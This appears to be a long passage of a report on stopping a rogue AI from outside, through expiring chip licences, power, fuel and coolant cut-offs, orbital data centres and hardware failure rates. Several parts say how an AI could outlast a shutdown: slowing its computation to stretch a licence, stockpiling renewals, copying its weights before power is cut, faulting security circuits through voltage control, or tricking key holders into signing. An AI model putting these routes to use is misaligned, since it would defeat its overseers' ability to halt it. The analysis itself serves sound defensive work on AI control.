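Ansari rates embedded off-switches and FlexHEG as needing research and development, which on his scale means they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry them. Work that began today would therefore have its full effect between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

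### How long should a licence last?

Suppose a licence lasts for a time T, the chip uses it up at a steady rate, and nobody has stored any renewals. If the authority decides to stop the chip just after renewing its licence, the chip runs for the full T. If the decision comes at a random moment, the chip runs for somewhere between zero and T, with an average of T/2.

A shorter licence stops a rogue system sooner but leaves less time to repair a broken link. If a chip renews its licence only at expiry, it will halt if the licence expires during an outage. For a licence of length T and an outage of length D that starts at a random time, the chance of a halt is D/T, or 100 percent if the outage lasts longer than the licence.

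| Licence length | Longest time to halt | Average time to halt | Chance that a 10-minute outage halts a healthy chip | One-day outage | Ten-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| One week | 7 days | 3.5 days | 0.1% | 14% | 100% |
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | Under 0.01% | 1% | 11% |

Only the one-hour licence expires soon enough to limit the damage from an agent that is attacking other computers, and it needs an almost continuous link. A satellite in low orbit with ten minutes of ground contact every 96 minutes, the pattern that Barma and colleagues assume, would lose its permission on every orbit. Its chips would be idle for at least 26 of the 96 minutes, even if it renewed at the last second of each contact. Relay satellites could provide a link between ground contacts, but the AI would then stop whenever the relay service went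 down.

A one-week licence outlasts most short faults. Petrie likewise recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to find another channel. The suggested fallbacks are satellite links and physically transported storage devices, though transporting a device would not work for a satellite. But three and a half days is a long time for a rogue agent, which could copy itself to other machines if its network connection stayed open. A one-week licence is therefore better as a backup to a remote stop command than as a substitute. The operator would send the command first, and if it failed, the computation would end when the licence expired, within a week.

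A 90-day renewal period is far too long for an emergency, but it could still make a smuggled chip nearly worthless. If the authority refused all further renewals, the buyer would get at most 90 days of use from a chip that could otherwise work for perhaps five years, or about 5 percent of its working life.

A false halt need not be a disaster. The chip stands idle only until the link returns and a new licence arrives, and a job that has saved its progress can continue from there. With a one-week licence, a one-day outage loses less than two hours of computing on average, though that average doesn't help a user who needs the system without interruption. A hostile government could also halt a rival's chips deliberately by jamming the link until their licences expire, which could take an hour or up to three months depending on the licence.

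Renewing early avoids most accidental halts. If a chip's one-week licence is renewed to a full week whenever it is half used, no outage shorter than three and a half days can stop the chip. But the chip will also run for at least three and a half days after renewals stop, and the average time to halt rises to five and a quarter days.

An owner could extend the running time much further by stockpiling allowance. The nonce prevents the owner from saving licences for later, because each licence works only with a number that the block has just issued. But in Petrie's design every licence adds to the block's allowance, so an owner who obtained ten weekly licences in one day could run for ten weeks, unless a power cut erased the accumulated allowance. To prevent this, the authority would have to count the licences it issued to each block, or the blocks would have to cap their allowance.

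The allowance is also measured in operations, not hours, so one that lasts a week at full speed would last ten weeks at a tenth of the speed. An AI that expected to be refused a renewal could slow down to keep running for longer, although it would get no more computation in total. A regulator worried about how much an AI can do may accept this, but one that needs the machine off by a set date would also want a clock in the design.

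### Physical possession, old chips and stolen keys

For most of the methods described so far, people are safer if somebody can reach the hardware. With an expiring licence, physical access also helps an adversary, who can take chips apart and practise on spares for years. Petrie mainly considers an adversary running a secret billion-dollar project to unlock chips in bulk. The design is also meant to withstand a state that openly works on chips in its possession, but that is harder and the design may fail.

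The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. That threshold makes sense for stopping a large training project, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips. An adversary who could unlock one chip a day by hand would have enough for a small server after about a week.

Orbit removes most of this danger. Nobody can put a chip under an ion beam while it circles the Earth, and only a few states could bring another spacecraft close to it. An expiring licence therefore suits satellites unusually well, provided the right chips were on board at launch. Before then, the owner could install older or altered chips. Petrie recommends taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes. For a satellite, inspectors would also have to check the hardware after assembly and seal it until launch.

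Many servers let software adjust the voltage of their processors. If the AI on board has that control, it might try to use it to cause faults in the chips' security blocks without anyone's help. The voltage controls should therefore be on the bus side of the satellite, where the payload can't access them.

Existing chips lack the off-switch, and no update can add the thousands of circuits it needs. Their share of total computing power will shrink quickly if production keeps growing. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of all Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, four years after all new chips began to include the off-switch, older chips would supply about 4 percent of the total. That would still be millions of chips that need no licence. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) also lists legacy hardware among the practical problems of moving to controls built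 into chips.

A thief who steals the signing key can issue unlimited licences, and every block on every chip will accept them. Losing all copies of the key is just as serious, because every chip that depends on it stops permanently once its allowance runs out. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each extra copy gives thieves another target. Requiring several parties to sign together reduces the danger from any one theft, and using separate keys for different batches of chips limits the damage. An agent might not need to steal a key if it could trick the authoriser's staff or software into signing.

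### Nvidia and the H20

An expiring licence gives whoever signs it power over the chip's owner. If they are in different countries, the owner has a strong reason to refuse such a chip. China raised this objection over Nvidia's H20 before any such chip existed. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. On July 31, 2025, soon after Washington had agreed to let sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor". The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

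Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature. On August 5, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that the company should not add a kill switch either, because a permanent way to disable chips would be a weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He contrasted kill switches with the tools for finding or wiping a lost phone, which the owner controls.

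Reber's security argument applies more to a secret channel that sends "off" signals than to an openly published licensing scheme. A hacker who broke into the communications of an embedded off-switch could block renewals but could not command every chip to halt at once, and week-long licences would give owners some days to respond. The argument is stronger against the signing key, because its loss or misuse would affect every chip that relied on it. An owner who knows about the licence also still depends on a foreign government being willing to renew it.

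Ansari considers the political objection more serious than the technical ones, because many states will not give one country the leverage that comes with being able to disable their chips. Requiring several countries to agree before chips are disabled might be more acceptable, but nobody has worked out the details. Without such an arrangement, buyers with a choice will probably prefer chips that need no licence, such as those Chinese firms make, even if they are slower.

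The argument for expiring licences is that export rules do little once a chip has left the seller. Gomes recounts that the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Until prosecutors brought smuggling charges in 2025, Nvidia had denied that such smuggling was taking place, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. With expiring licences, the authorities could have refused to renew permission for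 the smuggled chips, if they knew which chips had been smuggled.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the bill in Congress closest to this. It would require a way to check where exported AI chips are, but it would not help to stop them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies and electronic signals as the options in the draft. The strictest option would have a chip signal its location when it comes online.

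Such a signal can be hard to fake if it relies on timing. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers around the world would be enough and would cost under a million dollars over several years.

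The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives being more confident in private. He says they responded "yeah, of course we can do this" but put nothing in writing, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited by Newsroom America. Another industry group, the Information Technology Industry Council, objects that the chip bills could hurt American competitiveness and complicate export policy. A former congressional staff member said Nvidia was seen as the bill's biggest opponent, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

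Nvidia has since moved some way towards tracking its chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and signal delays to check whether they are where they should be. A smuggler is unlikely to install it, but Nvidia could notice if a chip disappeared from the system.

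The Chip Security Act passed unanimously out of committee in the House, and its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) explained in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his approval was the last the measures needed before joining the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act now has a good chance of becoming law, but it had not done so as of December 5.

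Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. The licence would be verified before the chip could connect. It could become an expiring licence if chips had to renew it regularly. A single check at connection would keep a smuggled chip from starting work but could not halt an AI that was already running.

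## Does dependence on power let outsiders stop an AI site?

An expiring licence can stop only the chips that need one, but every chip needs electricity, including old and smuggled ones. Most data centres buy their electricity from a separate company. An electric utility can open a circuit breaker at its own substation, and a pipeline operator can close a valve miles from the site. Neither needs a login, a key to the building or the AI company's consent. How soon the computers stop depends on the site's backup power.

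### A breaker outside the fence

Texas has already given its grid operator this kind of authority, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, lets the operator disconnect data centres remotely when the grid is under extreme stress, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The provision is nicknamed the "kill switch". The House committee's draft of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires the equipment for this to be in place before a large new site connects to the grid.

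The law is meant to prevent blackouts, and its powers apply only in an energy emergency. The draft also lets the operator tell large sites either to use less power or to switch to their own backup generators. Either one relieves the grid equally, but an AI on backup generators keeps running. According to Utility Dive, the signed law pairs the compulsory cuts with a voluntary scheme for sites of 75 megawatts or more. In the draft, sites in that scheme get at least 24 hours' notice, which would be far too long for stopping a rogue AI.

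The utility normally opens the breaker with a command from its control room, so an AI agent could try to block the command there. But it would have to break into a second organisation's systems, and the utility's staff could still drive to the substation and open the breaker by hand, even if the AI site itself is closed to outsiders.

If authorities didn't know where the AI was running, they would need a regional blackout, which would also hit hospitals and homes. Disconnecting a known, large site is much less likely to do so. As Pilz and Heim note, large data centres have entire substations of their own, so a utility can disconnect one without cutting power to the neighbourhood. Suddenly dropping a very large customer can disturb the grid, but grid operators can plan for that.

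Hospitals may also depend on what runs inside the data centre. Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) lists healthcare systems, transport and first responders among the users of its cloud. A power cut stops every customer's jobs, so it is better suited to a site that one company uses mostly for AI than to a general cloud data centre.

### Batteries for minutes, diesel for days

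If the utility cuts power to an AI site, batteries take over at once and the chips keep computing. Diesel generators start if the outage lasts more than a couple of minutes. Microsoft stores enough fuel on site to run its generators for up to 48 hours. The European Data Centre Association's *Data Centres Fuel Storage* (2020) gives 12 hours as the minimum for certification under the Uptime Institute's Tier system. Without new fuel deliveries, the computers would therefore stop between 12 and 48 hours after the power was cut.

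Some generators might fail sooner. Microsoft says its generators run for less than three hours a year, mainly to check that they work, so two days at full load would be unusual for them.

The largest AI sites would need millions of litres of diesel a day to run on generators alone. A site that draws 1 gigawatt, about as much as a city of a million people, uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day. A diesel generator produces about 3.8 kilowatt-hours per litre, so the site would burn about 6.3 million litres a day. A 12-hour reserve would be 3.2 million litres and a 48-hour reserve 12.6 million. If a road tanker carries 35,000 litres, the site would need 180 deliveries a day, or one every eight minutes.

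Unloading them would be difficult too. Data Center Frontier's *Fuel Resiliency Demands More Than Just a Fuel Supplier*, a sponsored article, reports that emptying a tanker takes 35 minutes with the right pipework. At that rate, five unloading bays could just keep up with deliveries. But most data centres have no central unloading point, and a pump truck takes more than twice as long to fill the tanks of a few generators. Microsoft has one tank per generator, so a 1-gigawatt site built that way with 3-megawatt generators would have more than 330 tanks to fill.

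Refuelling therefore gives outsiders another chance to stop the site. The supplier can refuse to deliver, or police can turn the tankers back at the gate. Nobody can hide 180 tankers a day. Fuel shortages could also stop the site without anyone intending it. The Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reported in April that the conflicts in the Middle East had raised diesel prices by up to 40 percent in the United States and 80 percent elsewhere.

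A fuel blockade limits the total energy the site can use, but the operator can make that energy last. Suppose the operator of the 1-gigawatt site switched off everything except 3 megawatts of equipment, enough for more than 200 eight-chip H100 servers and their cooling. One generator could supply them for 48 hours from its own tank, then the next could take over. If the wiring allowed this and the diesel didn't spoil, the servers could run for almost two years.

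Cutting the grid feed would end a large training run within days, because training needs most of the site. It would not reliably stop a finished model that fits on a few servers. Even 12 hours is long enough for an AI to copy its weights elsewhere if the network is still up, so the authorities would need to disconnect the site from the network before cutting its power, or at the same time. They could then use the remaining hours to get a court order and send people in to switch off the generators.

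### Sites that generate their own power

Operators can prepare for a power cut by generating their own electricity, and some already do for commercial reasons. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) reports that the wait for a grid connection reaches five years in many US regions. To avoid this wait, xAI installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation in Memphis, and OpenAI and Oracle ordered turbines for new sites in Texas.

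xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX and goes by SpaceXAI, has since expanded across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* covers some of the generators there. By September 2026, dozens of temporary gas turbines were powering the expansion, according to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. The company plans two more data centres at Southaven, as Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, reported in November.

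A site like this depends on the gas pipeline instead of the electric utility. Gas is much harder to store than diesel. If turbines turn 40 percent of the gas's energy into electricity, a 1-gigawatt site needs about 6 million cubic metres of gas a day at normal pressure, roughly a thousand times the volume of the diesel. Few sites could keep that much in reserve. If the pipeline operator closed the valve, the turbines would probably stop within minutes, so a site with only gas turbines and short-lived batteries would go down much sooner than one with grid power and diesel. The site's operator could remove this weakness by adding a grid connection or turbines that also burn diesel.

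Environmental regulators also have some authority over these sites, but they act slowly. In July 2026, SpaceXAI agreed with Mississippi's regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines at Southaven by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). Two weeks earlier, Stanciuc (2026) had reported on the regulator's emails about the site in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. Anyone planning to stop an AI by cutting its power needs to know what other power sources it has, and a company's own count may be wrong. The Texas draft addresses this by requiring large sites to disclose backup generators that can cover at least half of their demand.

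A site with solar panels and enough batteries needs no outside power supplier. Forethought's model of an off-grid solar site includes 80 kilowatt-hours of battery for every kilowatt of constant demand, enough for more than three days without sun. A 1-gigawatt site would need 80 gigawatt-hours of batteries and, by Forethought's estimate, 50 to 100 square kilometres of land, mostly for panels. Outsiders could see such a site from far away, but they would have to go there and cut cables to interrupt its power.

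Forethought estimates that the all-solar system costs about $20,300 per kilowatt of constant power, against $5,600 for one that uses solar panels, 12 hours of batteries and a gas turbine for bad weather. For 1 gigawatt, the difference is almost $15 billion. A company that only wants cheap electricity will probably choose the gas backup, but a government that expects a blockade might pay the difference. Even the cheaper system is hard to stop from outside, because the turbine supplies only about a tenth of its full output over the year. Closing the gas valve during a sunny week might have no effect.

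A nuclear reactor on site would leave outsiders even less to interrupt. Conventional reactors run for 18 months to two years between refuellings, so withholding fuel would take far too long to stop the site. The nuclear regulator could order a shutdown, and control rods can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but the plant's staff would have to obey. If the AI company employed them, or its government told them to ignore the regulator, outsiders would again need physical access.

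### Sunlight in orbit

An orbital data centre gets its electricity from solar panels, with no utility, pipeline or fuel truck. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, gives the share of time in sunlight as 60 to 98 percent, depending on the orbit. Companies planning orbital data centres favour a dawn-dusk orbit, which roughly follows the line between day and night on Earth. A satellite there seldom passes through the Earth's shadow, and Forethought assumes that its panels deliver power 95 percent of the time.

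Turyshev's formula for the shadow shows where a figure like this comes from:

share of an orbit in shadow = arccos(√(1 − (R/r)²) ÷ cos β) ÷ 180°

Here R is the Earth's radius, r is the distance from the Earth's centre to the satellite, and β is the angle between the Sun's direction and the plane of the orbit. At an altitude of 550 kilometres, a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit stays out of the Earth's shadow while β is above 67 degrees. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, β falls to about 59 degrees near one of the solstices. The formula then gives a shadow lasting 23 percent of the orbit, or 22 of its 96 minutes. The satellite passes through shadow during only about three months of the year, so it is in sunlight for about 95 percent of the year.

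For higher orbits, between roughly 1,400 and 2,000 kilometres, the same calculation gives no shadow at any time of year. SpaceX has applied to launch up to one million data centre satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres, according to a notice from the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026). Converge Digest's *SpaceX FCC filings outline orbital AI data centers built on optical mesh* reports that the company expects satellites in sun-synchronous orbits, which include dawn-dusk orbits, to be in sunlight more than 99 percent of the time.

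Batteries can cover the shadows that remain. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that a 35-minute shadow, longer than any in the 550-kilometre example, requires 0.73 megawatt-hours of storage per megawatt of computing, or about 5 to 10 tonnes of batteries. Designers could save that weight by letting the AI chips pause in the dark, but this would be a poor way to shut a system down. At 550 kilometres, controllers might have to wait up to nine months for the next shadow, and the chips could resume 22 minutes later. SpaceX's filing also describes shifting jobs between satellites as their power supply varies, so a job might continue on another satellite during the pause.

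Nobody on the ground can interrupt the sunlight that powers a satellite. Galaxy 15's battery drained only after the satellite turned its panels away from the Sun. The table compares power sources, assuming full load and no secret reserves. The times are rough estimates.

| Power source | Who could interrupt it without entering the site? | When would the computers stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with diesel backup | The utility, then the fuel suppliers | After 12 to 48 hours |
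| Piped gas with on-site turbines | The pipeline operator | Within minutes, if there is no other supply |
| Solar panels, batteries and gas backup | The pipeline operator, in bad weather only | When the batteries are empty |
| Solar panels with several days of batteries | Nobody | No outside cut-off |
| On-site nuclear reactor | The regulator, if the plant's staff obey | Soon after they shut the reactor down |
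| Solar panels in a dawn-dusk orbit | Nobody | No outside cut-off |

### Stopping the coolant

A site also depends on its cooling. A modern AI chip slows down at about 83 to 85 °C and switches itself off if it gets much hotter.

How long this takes depends mainly on whether air or liquid cools the servers. *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research from ASHRAE, the professional society of heating and cooling engineers, says that air-cooled servers warm up over 5 to 10 minutes. Liquid-cooled servers at full load throttle about 30 seconds after the coolant flow stops. *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, which reports experiments by Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia at Binghamton University, found that such a failure could shut a data centre down in less than a minute.

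Today's AI servers probably have even less time. The 30-second figure comes from a study of servers rated at up to 160 watts, whereas a single H100 draws up to 700 watts. According to Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*, a high-power chip reaches its limit in under a second, though Vertiv sells such protection.

Outsiders rarely control the cooling directly, because the pumps and fans are on the site. The main exception is water, which some data centres evaporate in cooling towers. These towers need a constant supply, and the water company could shut it off. Sites that use dry coolers instead would not be affected.

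A power cut can also stop the cooling. ASHRAE notes that chillers and pumps usually have no battery backup, so when the grid fails, the chips run on batteries while the coolant stops circulating until the generators start. If that takes more than about half a minute, a liquid-cooled site may throttle or shut down even if its diesel tanks are full. This is not a reliable way to stop a site, because operators can put the pumps on batteries, and even if they don't, the servers can restart once the generators are running.

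In orbit, chips can lose heat only by radiation from large panels, and a liquid usually has to carry the heat there. Turyshev considers a 25-kilogram module that uses 5 kilowatts and needs 500 joules to warm each kilogram by one degree. Without coolant, it warms by 5,000 ÷ (25 × 500) = 0.4 degrees per second, so a 25-degree safety margin is gone in about a minute. Turyshev therefore wants the hardware to cut the module's power within a few seconds, since moving its jobs elsewhere would take too long.

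This could give the satellite's operator a second way to stop the AI. If the switch on the payload's power line stuck closed, the control computer could turn off the coolant pump, and the modules' built-in protection would cut their power. If the AI disabled that protection and kept its chips at full load, they would overheat. But the operator would still need a working command path to the pump, so this wouldn't help an operator who had lost contact with the satellite.

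Like the fuel blockade, stopping the pump takes longer to work if the module uses less power. At a tenth of full power, the module would take ten minutes to use up its margin, and at some lower level it could run indefinitely, because some heat escapes through the satellite's structure. The protection therefore has to cut the power as soon as the coolant stops, even if the chips are still cool.

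## How long would the machines run if nobody could repair them?

An orbital data centre has no outside power supply that anyone could cut, but its parts still break. In data centres on Earth, technicians replace broken parts. Without repairs, an AI that had survived every other attempt to stop it might eventually run out of working hardware. How soon depends on how fast AI chips fail and how few the AI needs to keep running.

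### What Meta's failure figures count

The best-known figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Forethought derives an annual chip loss of about 9 percent from this cluster and assumes that a chip that fails in orbit is lost permanently.

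Forethought describes all 419 interruptions as hardware failures, but they include 54 software bugs. If each one had killed a chip, the annual loss would be 17 percent. The 9 percent figure apparently counts only two entries in Meta's list, 148 faulty GPUs and 72 faults in the chips' high-bandwidth memory:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9.1% a year

Even these 220 interruptions to a training job may not all have destroyed a chip. Training keeps thousands of chips in step, so a brief fault in one can halt them all. *Leto* (2026), which presents a method for restarting training on the same hardware, describes a memory error that ends the program on a chip but leaves the chip able to run a new program. It cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes fixed 73 percent of failures.

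Other clusters have lost fewer chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Chip and memory faults caused about 30 percent of them. If each server held eight chips, the number of these faults in a year would equal roughly 3 percent of the chips, a third of the Llama 3 rate. Faulty GPUs were once the main cause of interruptions, until Meta fixed specific faults and began removing malfunctioning chips early.

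*DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports on a year of running 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 GPUs, a model launched in 2017. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a restart or reboot. The other eight required new parts, but only one of the 128 GPUs had to be replaced. However, the operators had screened the GPUs beforehand, and used chips have already passed the period when early defects cause failures.

Other figures are higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. For orbit, Turyshev assumes, for planning purposes, that 12 percent of compute modules fail permanently each year. Nobody has yet operated enough AI chips in space to measure the true rate.

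### A slow decline

If a site loses a fraction f of its working chips each year and replaces none, the share still working after t years is (1 − f)<sup>t</sup>. At an annual loss of 9 percent, about 62 percent still work after five years (0.91<sup>5</sup>), half after about 7.3 years, and 10 percent after about 24.

| Annual loss | Where the rate comes from | Left after 5 years | Half gone after | 10% left after |
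|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Derived from Salpekar and colleagues | 86% | 23 years | 76 years |
| 9% | Forethought | 62% | 7.3 years | 24 years |
| 12% | Turyshev | 53% | 5.4 years | 18 years |
| 46% (5% a month) | Top of IBM's range, in *ReviveMoE* | 5% | 1.1 years | 3.7 years |

The longer times are rough guides, because failure rates change with age. In Turyshev's model, the failure rate is high at first, then steady for a long period, and then rises as parts wear out. A site could therefore decline much faster in its second decade than in its first.

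Chips fail too slowly at any of these rates to help in an emergency. At 9 percent a year, a cluster the size of Meta's loses about four chips a day, so an AI attacking other computers would hardly slow down over a week.

A trained model may need only one server to run, so losing most of the chips might not stop it. If 9 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, a cluster of 16,384 would take about 80 years to shrink to eight, enough for one server.

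The working chips would be scattered across servers, which makes them harder to use. The chance that all eight chips in a server still work after five years is 0.62<sup>8</sup>, or about 2 percent. Of the cluster's 2,048 servers, about 47 would be intact after five years and only one after ten. But even after ten years, about 780 servers would have at least four working chips. The network could link chips in different servers, and a compressed version of the model would need fewer of them. Old chips can also run fairly large models. The V100s in *DumpsterCluster*, for example, serve one with 70 billion parameters.

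A fault in something that many chips share, such as a coolant pump or a power converter, could end the computation much sooner. In orbit, all the chips on a satellite depend on its control computer and its ability to face the Sun. In an earlier paper, Turyshev considers cases in which 10 or 20 percent of satellites are permanently lost each year, for instance to radiation, debris or propulsion failure. If such losses came on top of Forethought's 9 percent, about 38 percent of a fleet's chips would remain after five years at the lower loss rate, and about 23 percent at the higher one. An AI confined to one satellite could stop suddenly, at a time nobody could predict.

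Anyone relying on breakdowns to stop an AI needs hardware failure rates to stay high. But engineers measure those rates in order to lower them, and Meta's experience suggests that the rates will fall.

### What gives out first in orbit

Solar panels wear out too. Forethought assumes cheap silicon cells that lose 8 percent of their power each year, which leaves 66 percent after five years, so its model starts with panels about 52 percent larger than the chips need. Because the chips fail slightly faster than the power declines, the surviving chips would always have enough power. If only 3 percent of chips failed each year, power would become scarce after about eight years, and the AI would have to leave some chips idle or run them more slowly. The better cells on the Gaofen-3 satellite lost only about 0.18 percent of their power a year, but cells of this type cost at least a hundred times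 as much per watt.

Satellites also use propellant to avoid debris and to offset drag from the traces of air present even at 500 kilometres. Turyshev estimates that a 50-tonne platform with 1 megawatt of computing would use 34 to 170 kilograms a year. Ten years' supply would be at most 1.7 tonnes, so an owner could easily launch it with enough. The thrusters may fail before the propellant runs out, since those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites have a rated life of only five years.

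Once a satellite can no longer correct its orbit, drag brings it down. From about 500 kilometres this usually takes a few years, depending on the satellite's shape and on solar activity, which makes the upper atmosphere expand. From 800 kilometres it takes a century or more, and from 1,000 kilometres many centuries. In a dawn-dusk orbit, panels that face the Sun are nearly edge-on to the direction of travel, so a satellite whose AI kept them facing the Sun would meet less drag than a tumbling one and stay in orbit longer.

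Of these processes, only re-entry is certain to end all computation on a satellite, and it also destroys the stored weights.

In higher orbits, radiation becomes the main limit. Forethought gives the dose behind a centimetre of aluminium as about 150 rad a year at 550 kilometres and 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year at 800 kilometres. When Google tested one of its AI chips in a proton beam, the memory first malfunctioned at 2,000 rad, but the chip had no permanent faults up to 15,000 rad. At 550 kilometres, a chip with that shielding would take about 13 years to reach 2,000 rad and about a century to reach 15,000. At 800 kilometres, it would reach 2,000 rad in one to two years and 15,000 in 7.5 to 15 years.

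| Height | Dose at which Google's chip first showed memory errors | Fall to Earth without propulsion | What probably limits the AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500–550 km | After about 13 years | A few years | Chip failures reduce capacity, then re-entry ends it |
| 800 km | After 1 to 2 years | A century or more | Radiation damage |
| 1,000 km and above | Probably sooner than at 800 km | Many centuries | Radiation damage |

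Memory errors need not stop an AI. A trained model's weights don't change as it runs, so the satellite can reload them from storage when they become corrupted. Thicker shielding would also help, and Forethought estimates that launching a 20-millimetre shell would cost about $200,000, compared with $9 million for the chips inside.

The planned constellations include orbits on both sides of this divide. A satellite at 550 kilometres with five-year thrusters would probably burn up within 10 to 15 years of launch if nobody serviced it. At 1,000 kilometres, people would have to wait for the electronics to fail, and nobody can say by what date they will have failed.

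### Sealed servers on the seabed

The best evidence on how long unattended servers last comes from Project Natick, in which Microsoft kept a sealed data centre underwater off Scotland's Orkney Islands for two years. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft: Servers in Our Underwater Data Center Are Super-Reliable* describes a 40-foot container with 864 servers in 12 racks. A cable from the shore supplied electricity and carried data. The project team brought the container up on July 9, 2020.

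Microsoft's undersea servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land, according to the company. TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* reports that 8 of the 855 servers failed, or about 0.5 percent a year. Microsoft's researchers suspected that the rate was low mainly because the container was filled with nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and because there were no people inside to bump into the equipment.

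If they are right, keeping technicians out may make hardware last longer, at least for the first couple of years. That gives us less reason to expect an unreachable AI to break down soon. But Natick's machines were ordinary servers in cold seawater, not racks of hot AI chips. A satellite also has no people on board to disturb the equipment, but it has to survive a rocket launch and then radiation.

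A seabed site is also easier to stop than a satellite. Somebody on shore could have cut Natick's power, and a ship could raise the container. Microsoft said in 2024 that it was no longer building undersea data centres. The Chinese company Highlander has continued, sinking commercial modules off the island of Hainan and, in 2025, building a site near Shanghai that draws most of its electricity from offshore wind. A site with its own wind turbines might not need a power company on shore, but ships could still reach it.

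### Robots that do the repairs

Everything so far assumes that failed parts are not replaced. Turyshev's August 2026 study examines what replacing them in orbit would require. Its example is a 1-megawatt cluster of ten satellites and one spare, with 200 compute modules of 5 kilowatts each. To replace a module, a robot first moves the module's jobs elsewhere and cuts its power and coolant. It then pulls the module out, inserts a new one and tests it. The whole process takes 60 to 90 minutes.

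The cluster would need about 400 such operations a year, counting all types of parts. That would take at most a fifth of one robot's working time, but Turyshev wants three or four robots so that they can rescue and repair one another. *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports that a 1-gigawatt cluster would need 400,000 operations a year and up to 25 tonnes of cargo a day, which is more than today's rockets can deliver.

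Just keeping an AI running would require much less maintenance. More than 80 percent of the operations are planned replacements, many of them to install newer chips or storage. Only about 70 a year deal with parts that have failed or reached the end of their life. Repairs alone would take 1.3 to 2 tonnes of parts a year, compared with 5.3 to 9 tonnes for all operations.

If people on Earth stopped sending parts, the 21 spare compute modules in Turyshev's cluster would last about ten and a half months on average, since 24 are expected to fail each year. The spare satellite holds 20 more, enough for another ten months. After that, the cluster would slowly lose computing capacity as modules failed. An owner who expected to lose supplies could stock ten years' worth of modules. These would weigh about 6 tonnes, roughly a tenth of the cluster's mass, but the owner would have to buy more than twice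 as many modules in total.

It is uncertain whether robots could do the repairs. On a nine-point scale of technical readiness, Turyshev gives 2 to 4 to a robot that repairs another robot, and the same to the whole cluster. Robots on the International Space Station have replaced batteries and cameras, but people on the ground controlled them. Robots would still need human help with some jobs, and a large orbital site would need it more often than a small one. If one operation in a thousand needed help, the 1-megawatt cluster would need it about once every two and a half years, and a 1-gigawatt cluster about 400 times a year.

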